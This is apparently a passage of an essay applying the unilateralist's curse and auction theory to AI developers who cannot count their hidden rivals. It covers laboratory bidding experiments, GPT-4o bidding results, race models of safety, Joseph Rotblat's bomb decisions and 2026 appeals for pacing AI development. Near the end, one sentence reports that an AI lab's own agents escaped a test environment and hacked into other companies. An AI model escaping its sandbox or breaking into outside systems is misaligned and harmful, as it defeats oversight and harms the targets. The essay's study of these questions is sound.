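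Leyton-Brown and colleagues knew of no general method for finding equilibria when bidders have different information about how many bidders there are. They avoided the problem with side payments. When a member of a bidding ring wins, it pays the ring the difference between its bid and the higher bid that its knowledge of the ring would have justified. This cancels the effect of the extra knowledge, so ring members and outsiders can bid by the same formula. AI developers have no comparable payments, and those that know more will act differently from those that know less.

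Suppose visibility is one-sided, with six of the ten developers public and four secret. The public developers see only each other, so they believe there are six. Each secret developer sees the six public ones and itself but not the other three secret ones, so it believes there are seven. All ten developers undercount. Someone takes a bad step 59% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.320.

A secret developer can do better if it considers that each public developer has allowed for only five others. With a favourable signal of its own and silence from all six public developers, it should put the odds that the step is good at 0.8 to 1 and hold back. If all four secret developers do this, the expected loss falls to 0.292. But the public developers cannot count on programmes they don't know about to hold back, since those programmes may not share their goals.

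Public developers may also overcount if they treat every gap in the chip accounts as a sign of a hidden rival. One-sided visibility leads to undercounting only among developers that count only the rivals they can see.

### Guessing what count the others use

The secret developers' reasoning depends on what the public ones believe, and every developer faces the same problem, because what a developer can infer from the others' inaction depends on how readily they act. Even a developer that knows the true count has to guess what count the others are using.

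Suppose one of ten developers knows there are ten, while the other nine believe there are five. Those nine act readily, so their inaction is evidence against the step by about 12 to 1. Even with a favourable signal, the informed developer should put the chance that the step is good at only 20%, so it should always hold back. If the other nine believe there are twenty, they are so reluctant to act that their inaction is evidence against the step by only 1.7 to 1. The informed developer should then put the chance at 64% after a favourable signal, and act whenever it receives one.

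The informed developer can do much more good when the other nine overcount than when they undercount. If they undercount, it lowers the expected loss from 0.349 to 0.335 by holding back, but it cannot stop any of them from acting. If they overcount, it can make up for their excessive caution by acting, which lowers the loss from 0.334 to 0.266 because it in effect becomes the one developer that decides.

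Compensating for other developers' excessive caution is risky without knowing how many others are doing the same. If three of the ten compensate for the caution of the other seven, almost all the benefit disappears. If four do, the expected loss is 0.367, which is worse than if nobody had tried. A developer would therefore have to guess how many others have noticed the overcaution, as well as how cautious the rest are. Holding back because it suspects others undercount is less risky. If four of the ten held back completely while the other six believed there were five developers, the loss would fall further, to 0.296.

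### Whether people adjust to the number of rivals

All these calculations assume that developers apply the right correction for the number of capable developers they believe exist. Thaler points out that a bidder can understand the winner's curse and still underestimate how much to adjust for the presence of other bidders. Laboratory auctions suggest that this mistake is common.

In the best-known test, which Kagel and Levin published in 1986, people bid higher when they had more rivals. The subjects had already taken part in at least one similar experiment. In each auction, the experimenters chose a random value for an item that was worth the same to everyone, and gave each bidder a private estimate of that value that was wrong by no more than a known margin. The highest bidder won and paid their bid. Afterwards everyone saw the true value and all the bids and estimates.

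The necessary correction is easy to calculate in this design. If errors are spread evenly over the margin, the highest of four estimates is too high by 60% of the margin on average, and the highest of seven by 75%. A bidder that wins with the highest estimate has to reduce its bid by at least that much to avoid losing money on average. The table gives the results as Kagel and Levin report them in their survey. (Thaler gives slightly different averages for the experiment.)

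| Result | 3 or 4 bidders | 6 or 7 bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit in theory | $7.48 | $4.82 |
| Actual average profit | $4.32 | −$0.54 |
| Winning bids too high to break even on average | 19% | 54% |

Some subjects bid in both small and large groups. In one series their average profit fell from $7.53 in small groups to a loss of $2.92 in large ones, and in another from $1.70 to a loss of $2.74. They had learned to bid profitably against two or three rivals, but not to adjust when there were more.

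The economists Hansen and Lott objected that reckless bidding might have been rational, since subjects could not lose more than their starting balance. Kagel and Levin replied that this would have made small groups bid more aggressively than large ones, because a high bid is more likely to win against few rivals. In the data, large groups bid more aggressively. Another team almost eliminated bankruptcies, partly by having subjects work off their losses with jobs such as photocopying, and largely confirmed the original results.

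A more serious limitation is that the winner paid its own bid. Facing more rivals gave bidders one reason to bid higher and another to bid lower, and the two almost cancelled out. For most estimates, the equilibrium bid is close to the bidder's own estimate minus the full margin, however many rivals there are. Ideal bidders would therefore have changed their bids very little as the number of rivals grew, so the experiment is a poor test of whether people become more cautious when they should.

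Auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid are a better test, because in theory bids should clearly fall as the number of rivals rises. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995), in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior*, found that bidders did not lower their bids when they faced more rivals. According to the later survey, their bids did not change at all. This experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to the developers' problem.

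In results reported by Kagel and Levin, subjects with a great deal of practice no longer lost money, but they still did relatively worse against more rivals. In auctions where the winner paid its own bid and estimates could be wrong by up to $18, groups of four earned $3.37 per auction, half of what theory predicted, while groups of seven earned $0.76, a fifth of the prediction. These subjects had received fuller and faster feedback than most bidders get outside a laboratory.

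If developers behaved similarly, they might learn the right level of caution for a small pool and keep it as the pool grew. Suppose they act on 53% of favourable signals, which is right for four developers, and still do so when there are ten. Someone then takes a bad step 76% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.383. They lose about half the benefit of correcting for the curse, even if they all know there are now ten developers.

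Evidence from real auctions is more encouraging. Hong and colleagues studied contracts auctioned by the State of New Jersey and estimated that, for a large subset, the state's median cost rose with competition, as one would expect if firms bid more cautiously against more rivals. *Entry and Bidding in Common and Private Value Auctions* (De Silva, Jeitschko and Kosmopoulou, 2009) offers another possible explanation, which is that firms often have to pay to prepare a bid before they know how many rivals they face. In its model, a larger pool of potential bidders can raise the buyer's cost even when each firm's costs are its own and there is no winner's curse. Rising costs are therefore not enough to show that firms adjust correctly.

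### Whether language models adjust

A developer might ask a language model to help it decide, but some models have made the same mistake as people. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4o bid against each other for an item worth between $20 and $29. Each copy was given an estimate of the item's value that could be up to $20 too high or too low, and was told to maximise its expected profit. The copies bid in one auction at a time, with no feedback from earlier ones.

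| Number of bidders | Winner's average profit, paying its own bid | Auctions with a profit | Winner's average profit, paying the second-highest bid | Auctions with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

The models could have lost more in larger groups even if they partly adjusted their bids for the number of rivals. If every bidder bid a fixed amount below its estimate, whatever the number of rivals, the average loss for a winner paying its own bid would grow by $3.00 between four and seven bidders, and it grew by $3.01. When the winner paid the second-highest bid, the same behaviour would have reduced the average profit by $6.00, but it fell by $4.13. GPT-4o may have adjusted somewhat in the second format, or its bids may have risen by less than a dollar for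 each extra dollar in its estimate.

Shah and colleagues compare these results with human losses of $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven, which they attribute to the 1986 experiment. In Kagel and Levin's survey, those figures come from a different experiment, in which one bidder knew the item's exact value. The small groups in the 1986 experiment made a profit, so GPT-4o did considerably worse than people with some practice.

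GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. It bid almost perfectly when each bidder had its own private value for the item. When the value was the same for everyone and the winner paid its own bid, its bids deviated from the theoretical bid by 30% on average, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. But those auctions always had three bidders, so they don't show whether GPT-5-mini would bid more cautiously against more rivals.

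## When the number of actors is evidence about the danger

A company that wants a loan knows more about its own prospects than the banks do, and it chooses how many banks to ask. If weak companies ask more banks than strong ones, a request is evidence that the company is weak, even before the bank looks at its accounts. The calculations so far leave out this kind of inference because they assume that the number of capable developers is unrelated to whether the step is good.

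Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, study auctions without that assumption. The object's value is either high or low and is the same for every bidder, and the number of bidders depends on which it is. Each bidder sees only their own signal, not the value or the number of bidders. The highest bidder wins and pays their bid.

When there are many bidders, the outcome depends on one ratio. It is the strength of the best possible signal, meaning how many times likelier that signal is if the value is high, multiplied by

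(bidders if the value is high) / (bidders if the value is low).

The ratio compares the number of bidders with signals close to the most optimistic one when the object's value is high with the number when it is low. If the ratio is above 1, the winning bid tends to be higher when the object is worth more, so the price is informative about the value. If it is below 1, there are more of these bidders when the value is low, and the winning bid is almost certain to be the same in both cases, so the price provides no information about the value. Being in the auction then lowers even the most optimistic bidder's estimate below an outsider's, which Lauermann and Wolinsky call a "participation curse".

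An earlier version, *A Common Value Auction with State Dependent Participation* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2016), gives an example with small numbers. An object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and it attracts six bidders if it is worth 0 but two if it is worth 1. The best signal favours the high value by 1.5 to 1, so the ratio is 1.5 × 2/6, or 0.5. All the bidders can bid the same amount, anywhere from 1/3 to 0.4, whatever their signals. A bidder who offered slightly more would be sure to win, but even with the best signal would expect the object to be worth only 1/3. Staying in the tie is safer, because a bidder wins the worthless object one time in six and the valuable one half the time.

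### Two opposite links for AI

A larger number of capable AI developers could be evidence that a step is more dangerous or that it is less dangerous. Both links, described below, are hypotheses, and the auction models show only what would follow if each were true.

If a dangerous capability is cheap, more developers can publish a model that has it, and more criminals can afford to adapt and run that model. A large number of capable developers is then evidence that publishing is more dangerous. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, though, because publishing a model adds less to the danger if almost anyone could build a similar one.

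If companies build a capability only when their early evidence about its safety is reassuring, a high count is evidence that the capability is safe. That assumption is at least plausible, given the point Bostrom and colleagues make about actors that stay out because they disapprove. But companies also build things because customers will pay for them or because a competitor has done so, which weakens the evidence. If each of ten companies builds exactly when its own 75%-accurate signal is favourable, and seven build, the odds that the step is good are 81 to 1. If they instead build half the time after a favourable signal and 40% of the time after an unfavourable one, the odds are only 1.7 to 1.

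A developer that entered because its own signal was favourable should not count its entry as further evidence. Lauermann and Wolinsky show that when bidders enter on the strength of their own signals, a bidder learns nothing more from being in the auction. If each of ten companies builds only after a favourable signal, a good step produces 7.5 builders on average and a bad one 2.5. That three-to-one ratio is the same evidence that each builder already has from its favourable signal. The problem is therefore the same as with a known count of ten, and each builder should act 22% of the time. The relevant count is the number of companies that considered the capability, not the number that built it.

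### Three developers or nine

A developer's own presence among the capable developers is additional evidence only if something other than its own signal determines how many there are, such as the cost of the capability or research that reassured investors. Suppose this condition holds, and there are three capable developers if the step is good and nine if it is bad. As before, good and bad steps are equally likely and signals are right 75% of the time.

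Because of size bias, a developer's presence favours the larger pool by three to one, which here is also evidence that the step is bad. A favourable signal favours a good step by three to one. The two cancel, so a developer with a favourable signal should think the step no better than a coin toss. If the numbers are reversed, with nine developers for a good step and three for a bad one, the same signal leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour. (A leading laboratory that would have the capability in either case should ignore its own presence and start from 3 to 1.)

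Being decisive, by contrast, is evidence of a small pool, because a small pool is more likely to contain nobody else who acts. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, find the same two effects among voters. Taking part in an election is evidence for the possibility in which more people vote, while casting the deciding vote is, other things being equal, evidence for the one in which fewer do.

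If three developers could take a good step but nine could take a bad one, the others' inaction is only weak evidence that the step is bad. When all developers follow their own signals, that inaction counts against the step by only 1.6 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 if the pool were known to be three. If instead nine could take a good step and three a bad one, inaction counts against the step by 36,864 to 1, because eight developers with mostly favourable evidence would hardly ever all hold back.

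The table shows the best common rule in each case. In the first row, included for comparison, three and nine developers are equally likely regardless of the step's merits.

| Number of developers | Odds that the step is good, given a favourable signal and being capable | Best common s | Someone takes a bad step | Everyone misses a good step | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or nine, unrelated to the step | 3 to 1 | 0.38 | 42% | 21% | 0.316 |
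| Three if good, nine if bad | 1 to 1 | 0.76 | 85% | 8% | 0.465 |
| Nine if good, three if bad | 9 to 1 | 0.34 | 24% | 7% | 0.152 |

Developers should act most readily in the second row, even though a high count is bad news there. But no rule reduces their expected loss much. The expected number of favourable signals is 2.25 whether the step is good or bad, which is the borderline case of Lauermann and Wolinsky's ratio (3 × 3/9 = 1). The best rule has an expected loss of 0.465, against 0.470 if everyone follows their own signal and 0.500 if nobody ever acts. If taking a bad step is even a tenth worse than missing a good one, the best rule is never to act.

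A stronger link can trap developers in a bad equilibrium. Suppose there is one developer if the step is good and nine if it is bad. The best rule is then never to act, which has an expected loss of 0.500. If everyone follows their own signal instead, the expected loss is 0.587, yet no developer has a reason to stop. A developer with a favourable signal reasons that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case it is probably alone and the step is probably good. It puts the odds that the step is good at 3.3 to 1. Ekmekci and Lauermann prove that large elections have a similar problem. Whenever the expected number of voters depends on the facts, there are equilibria in which the policy suited to the smaller electorate wins whether or not it is right, even though the voters together have enough information to choose correctly.

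A developer that finds the two links equally plausible can use the first row, because an even mixture of the second and third rows is the same as a count unrelated to the step. If taking a bad step is as bad as missing a good one, using s = 0.38 when one of the links in fact holds adds little to the expected loss: 0.015 if a high count is bad news and 0.001 if it is good news. The increases are larger and further apart when taking a bad step is twice as bad as missing a good one. The rule for unrelated counts is then to act on 13% of favourable signals, which adds 0.12 if a high count is bad news and 0.04 if it is good news. So when a step could do serious harm, I would give the cheap-capability hypothesis more attention than its probability alone would justify.

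### What silence reveals

A developer can sometimes see that a step has been possible for months and that nobody seems to have taken it. Many others may have considered it and refrained. Alternatively, hardly anyone else may be able to take it, or someone may have already taken it unnoticed.

Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, model the first two possibilities. Investors come across an opportunity at random times, and each can see earlier investments but not how many people considered the opportunity or turned it down. Someone who finds an empty taxi queue faces the same ambiguity, because cabs may come so often that nobody has to wait, or it may not be a taxi queue at all. The probability that nobody has invested by a given time is e^(−A), where A is the rate at which people would have invested, added up over the period. A is larger for a good investment, so as time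 passes without anyone investing, evidence builds that the investment is bad.

In the example with 75% signals, silence cancels a favourable signal once an average of about 2.2 other developers have had the chance to act and would have followed their own signals. Any developer that becomes capable after that should hold back whatever its signal, so further silence adds no information, however long it lasts.

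The same thing happens in one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, where the best signal favours a good investment by about 2.7 to 1. The chance that nobody ever invests is 14% if the investment is good and, by their formulas, 39% if it is bad. Even a complete lack of investment therefore only cancels the best signal. The evidence from inaction can grow without limit only if some people may receive arbitrarily strong signals, because their failure to act remains informative.

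Herrera and Hörner stress that investors can interpret silence correctly only because they all know how often others come across the opportunity. AI developers don't know how often others become capable, and that rate may depend on how dangerous the step is. If three times as many developers become capable when the step is bad as when it is good, the expected number of actions is the same in both cases, so silence is not evidence either way. If an average of one other developer becomes capable when the step is bad and three do when it is good, silence is 7.4 times as likely when the step is bad.

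The next table gives the probability of seeing no action under different explanations, assuming developers decide without seeing one another's choices. The last row also assumes that outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing any given action.

| Explanation for the silence | Chance of silence if the step is good | Chance of silence if it is bad | Strength of the evidence against the step |
|---|---|---|---|
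| Eight others followed their own signals | 0.002% | 10% | 6,561 to 1 |
| Eight others acted on 24% of favourable signals | 20% | 61% | 3 to 1 |
| Two others followed their own signals | 6% | 56% | 9 to 1 |
| Nobody else can act | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Eight others followed their own signals, mostly unseen | 27% | 66% | 2.4 to 1 |

The possibility that nobody else can act weakens the case for deference most. Suppose a developer with a favourable signal thinks either that eight others have assessed the step and followed their signals or that there are no others. It should defer only if, before accounting for the silence, it was at least 95% sure that the eight existed. With two others instead of eight, the threshold falls to 84%, because two developers are more likely than eight to all stay silent.

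A developer could hardly publish weights without others noticing, but a company or a state could secretly use a model internally to design its successor. If a second developer doing this would change nothing, its choice matters only if no hidden actor has already done it. It should therefore decide as if all the others had really refrained, using the figure of 6,561 to 1 rather than 2.4 to 1. If every additional use adds to the danger, however, its choice still matters after someone else has acted, and it has to allow for the weaker evidence.

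Other developers may also be waiting for somebody else to go first. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study firms that can learn from one another's investments. According to Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper, having an opportunity is good news because opportunities are more common when returns are high. That resembles the hypothesis about reassured entrants. Yet the firms still delay, and beyond a certain point adding more of them only increases the number who wait, so a large pool can be about as inactive as a small one. Delay of this kind matters mainly for steps that each developer takes for itself. Herrera and Hörner prove that if the first investment ends the game and the others don't delay, nobody gains by waiting.

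People may also infer too much from not seeing others act. In an experiment described in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, subjects saw how many earlier subjects had invested but not how many had declined, and they didn't know their own place in the sequence. Some ignored their own signals and refused to invest, although the theory predicted they wouldn't.

A developer can learn more easily from others' inaction when it knows who has examined the step. If it knows that two others examined the step and held back, though they would have acted on favourable evidence, the odds against the step are 3 to 1 even after its own favourable signal. It doesn't need to know how many hidden actors there are, as long as their number is unrelated to the danger, because their inaction could only strengthen the case against acting.

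But refusals are evidence about the danger only if they were based on the merits of the step. The four governments that kept the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb secret had military reasons to do so, so *The Progressive* could infer little from their silence about whether publication would be good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his peers had the clearance to see such documents and presumably did not think that leaking them would serve the common good. Ellsberg had a better idea than most unilateralists of who else could have acted, but some of those people may have held back because they were afraid of going to prison.

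## Whether unseen rivals argue for restraint or for haste

A developer that begins to suspect it has more hidden rivals can conclude that it should hold back more, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, or that it should go ahead, because somebody else will take the step anyway.

The argument for restraint goes like this:

1. Any capable actor can take the step alone, and each judges it on noisy evidence.
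2. One developer's choice changes the outcome only if all the others hold back.
3. If the others judged the step on its merits, their holding back is evidence against it, and the evidence is stronger if there are more of them.
4. A developer that raises its estimate of the count should therefore be more reluctant to act.

The argument for haste starts from the same suspicion:

1. There are probably many capable actors, some of them hidden.
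2. With so many, at least one will almost certainly take the step.
3. Holding back will therefore not prevent it.
4. The developer may as well take the step itself.

Even if the first three statements in the argument for haste are true, the fourth doesn't follow. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, so acting achieves nothing if another developer is going to act anyway. A developer's choice therefore matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the argument for restraint applies.

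Suppose ten developers each follow their own signal, which is right 75% of the time. A developer with a favourable signal can be 98% sure that at least one of the other nine will act. Its own choice matters only in the remaining 2% of cases, when the other nine signals are all unfavourable and the odds are 6,561 to 1 that the step is bad. With twenty developers, the chance that somebody else acts rises to 99.9%. A larger number of developers makes each one's choice matter less often, but acting still does more harm than good when it does matter.

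Developers who accept the argument for haste can also make its second premise true. If all ten accept it and act regardless of their signals, someone is certain to take a bad step. If they instead apply the correction for a known count, that happens 43% of the time.

### What the model leaves out

The argument for haste gets stronger if being first brings a benefit. Suppose the first developer to act wins a prize, such as a lead in the market, and chance decides who is first if several act. The developer cares about the prize as well as the common good. The table shows how large the prize must be, as a fraction of the harm done by a bad step, for acting to be worthwhile, assuming all the other developers follow their own signals.

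| Actor count | Chance that somebody else acts, given a favourable signal | Prize needed to act on a favourable signal | Prize needed to act on an unfavourable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With twenty developers, a prize worth a fiftieth of the harm is enough to make a developer act against its own evidence. As the number of developers grows, the chance that any one developer's choice determines the outcome shrinks much faster than its chance of being first, so the prize comes to dominate the decision. The argument for haste is valid here and gets stronger with more developers, but it rests on the developer's own gain. Somebody wins the prize in any case, so the group gains nothing from the competition for it.

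A prize also undermines the correction for the curse. When ten developers use the rule for a known count, each is indifferent between acting and holding back after a favourable signal, so any prize gives each a reason to act. In one equilibrium with a prize of 0.10, each developer acts on 30% of favourable signals, which raises the chance of a bad step from 43% to 54%. In another, all ten follow their own signals, which raises it to 94%. A developer that expects its rivals to be hasty then has a reason to be hasty too.

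Haste looks worse if every additional actor adds to the harm. Suppose each developer that runs a dangerous system has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. If ten are already running one, the total risk is about 40%, and an eleventh raises it to about 43%. The eleventh developer adds three percentage points instead of the five it would add alone, so most of the harm it does remains even with ten others. In this case the third premise of the argument for haste, that holding back prevents nothing, is false.

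The best argument for haste is that a careful developer can displace a careless one. Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a suspected rival's has a 20% chance. If nobody else would act, going ahead adds five percentage points of risk. If the rival exists and would act, going ahead first and stopping it lowers the risk by fifteen points. Leaving aside any other benefits, going ahead is worthwhile if the chance of such a rival is above 25%.

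That threshold assumes the rival always gives up. If it gives up only half the time, and otherwise both systems run, the chance that a rival exists has to be at least 48% to justify going ahead. If it gives up less than about one time in five, going ahead is a mistake even if the rival certainly exists. More suspected rivals make it more likely that at least one is real, but they also make displacement harder. A careful developer that replaces one of five careless rivals reduces the total risk by only six percentage points.

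The developer also has to be right about being more careful, and the unilateralist's curse applies to that judgment too. Suppose ten developers are equally careful, but each has an independent one-in-four chance of wrongly believing that it is by far the safest. There is a 94% chance that at least one will believe this, and the developers who do are the ones who will go ahead.

### A race in which somebody always wins

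In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so cutting precautions makes it faster. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

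Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The count has a simple role when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at

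s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner, so each bears less of the cost of its own carelessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas with μ = 5 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
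|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

The risk rises with the number of teams in all three columns. It also rises as teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%.

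Both patterns have exceptions. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams, 1% with five and 17% with ten. A few extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team. With two teams, the same enmity and μ = 1, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 56% to 42%, though the risk would be zero if neither team knew even its own capability.

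In all these cases, the teams know how many of them there are. The formula for teams that know no capabilities can be extended to an unknown number of teams. Suppose two teams and eight teams are equally likely, and e is 1. After allowing for size bias, each team puts its chance of winning at one in five, so it chooses the safety level that would be right for exactly five teams. If μ is 2, the risk is then 60%, and telling the teams the true number would reduce it to 38% on average. If μ is 5, the risk is zero, and telling them would raise it to 19%, because teams that learned there were eight would start cutting safety. Whether revealing the number helps therefore depends on how much a team can gain by cutting safety.

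In the example used in earlier sections, by contrast, learning whether there are one or nine developers lowers the expected loss from 0.356 to 0.274. Those developers all want the same outcome, so they can agree to ignore any information that would make their common rule worse. Racing teams want to beat one another, so each uses what it learns to decide how much safety to give up, and none can trust the others to ignore the same information.

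The race model is a poor guide to whether to take a step at all, because in the model somebody always builds the AI and the teams choose only how carefully to do it. In a real case, the assumption that somebody else will act anyway may be wrong.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on that premise in 1939. Early that year in Warsaw, he found that splitting uranium atoms released spare neutrons and realised that a chain reaction could produce a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on such weapons. But he feared that other scientists, particularly in Germany, might not share his scruples.

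According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, a German article that mentioned possible military uses added to Rotblat's fear. In August 1939 he consulted his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no obvious flaw in the idea. Wertenstein said he would not work on a bomb himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany invaded Poland within days. Rotblat then took his proposal to James Chadwick, who headed his Liverpool laboratory, and began experiments there later that year. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it.

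This reasoning doesn't contain the mistake in the simple argument for haste. The value of a bomb depended on who else had one, so a German bomb would have given Rotblat a reason to build a British one that he would not otherwise have had.

Fear of a German project had some basis in 1939, because Germany had started one that April. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, the Americans mostly saw themselves as catching up until 1942. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) recounts that the fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942 and outlasted the evidence. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no access to intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans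 were as able and as well informed as his own side.

The Germans knew roughly as much as the Americans. But at about the time the Americans decided to build a bomb, the Germans decided that it would take too much effort and wrongly concluded that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The Americans, meanwhile, were overestimating the Germans.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American one, the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He first wanted an explanation for every report that suggested otherwise. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission found that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one, but Wellerstein thinks Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring.

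Rotblat had joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944. He soon saw how much effort the bomb required even with American resources, and concluded that Germany was unlikely to manage it. He stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, that Groves remarked over dinner in March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, but it was not why he left, according to The New York Review of Books, which had corresponded with him. He decided to go when Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, after agreeing with the security officers to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

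Historians have questioned parts of this account. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home, and Chadwick had an interest in removing non-British scientists from the British team, including Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's article suggests, "but no less noble". *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also finds that Rotblat's papers contradict some of what he wrote.

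Rotblat's motives may have been mixed, but hardly anyone else left when the German threat disappeared. He recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work was used. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

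In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, the physicist Robert Wilson describes a meeting he called in early 1945 to ask why they were still building a bomb when Germany was all but beaten. About twenty people came, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They concluded that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that the founders of the United Nations would know it existed. In June 1945, a group in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer and Compton rejected the proposal.

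Groves had discussed the same question with the undersecretary of war in March 1945. By his record, they agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Military planners had favoured a Japanese target since May 1943. The physicist Hans Bethe, quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*, was amazed to learn this decades later, because the scientists had believed until Germany surrendered that it was the first target.

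Fear of a rival helped start the project, but by the time that fear faded, the project had acquired other purposes. One scientist's departure could not stop it because the others carried on. A developer that speeds up because of a suspected rival also risks continuing after the suspicion fades, so it should decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop. A developer could hardly ever meet Groves's standard of proof, because nobody can explain away every hint of a secret programme.

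Rotblat may still have been right to speak up in 1939, because a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and even a modest chance of one may have justified starting work. His decision may also not have mattered much. Bostrom and colleagues write that he unilaterally triggered Britain's bomb project, but Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls began work on the idea independently in Birmingham, so Britain would probably have had a project without him. Rotblat had overestimated the German threat and didn't know that Frisch and Peierls were working on the same idea. Forty years later, he could not promise that he would act differently in a similar situation.

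### Appeals to rivals in 2026

Competition between AI developers has also become an argument for joint restraint. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

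The signatories worry about intense competition while automation is speeding up AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they want mechanisms for future coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down yet. They accept that a company may achieve little by holding back alone, and conclude that companies need a way to hold back together.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. The unilateralist's curse differs in that everyone wants the same outcome. Developers with shared aims can gain a lot by comparing their evidence, but those in a prisoner's dilemma also need a way to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Hidden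 developers make this much harder.

A developer can still hold back alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", saying this would give society time to prepare for the new capabilities.

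A pause is riskier for a developer with a close rival. Suppose the leading developer waits three months before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one, and its nearest rival doesn't wait. If the rival were six months behind, the leader would still be ahead afterwards, but a rival only two months behind could overtake it. To judge the risk of waiting, the leader needs to know how far behind its nearest rival is, which it can't learn from a count of hidden developers.

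## Deferring without a reliable count

The corrections described so far require either the number of capable developers or a probability for each possible number. The evidence about secret programmes may be too thin to provide either. A developer that knows only that the count is between one and a hundred can plan for the worst count in that range, follow a norm that doesn't depend on the count, or try to get the count from someone who knows it.

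### Preparing for the worst plausible count

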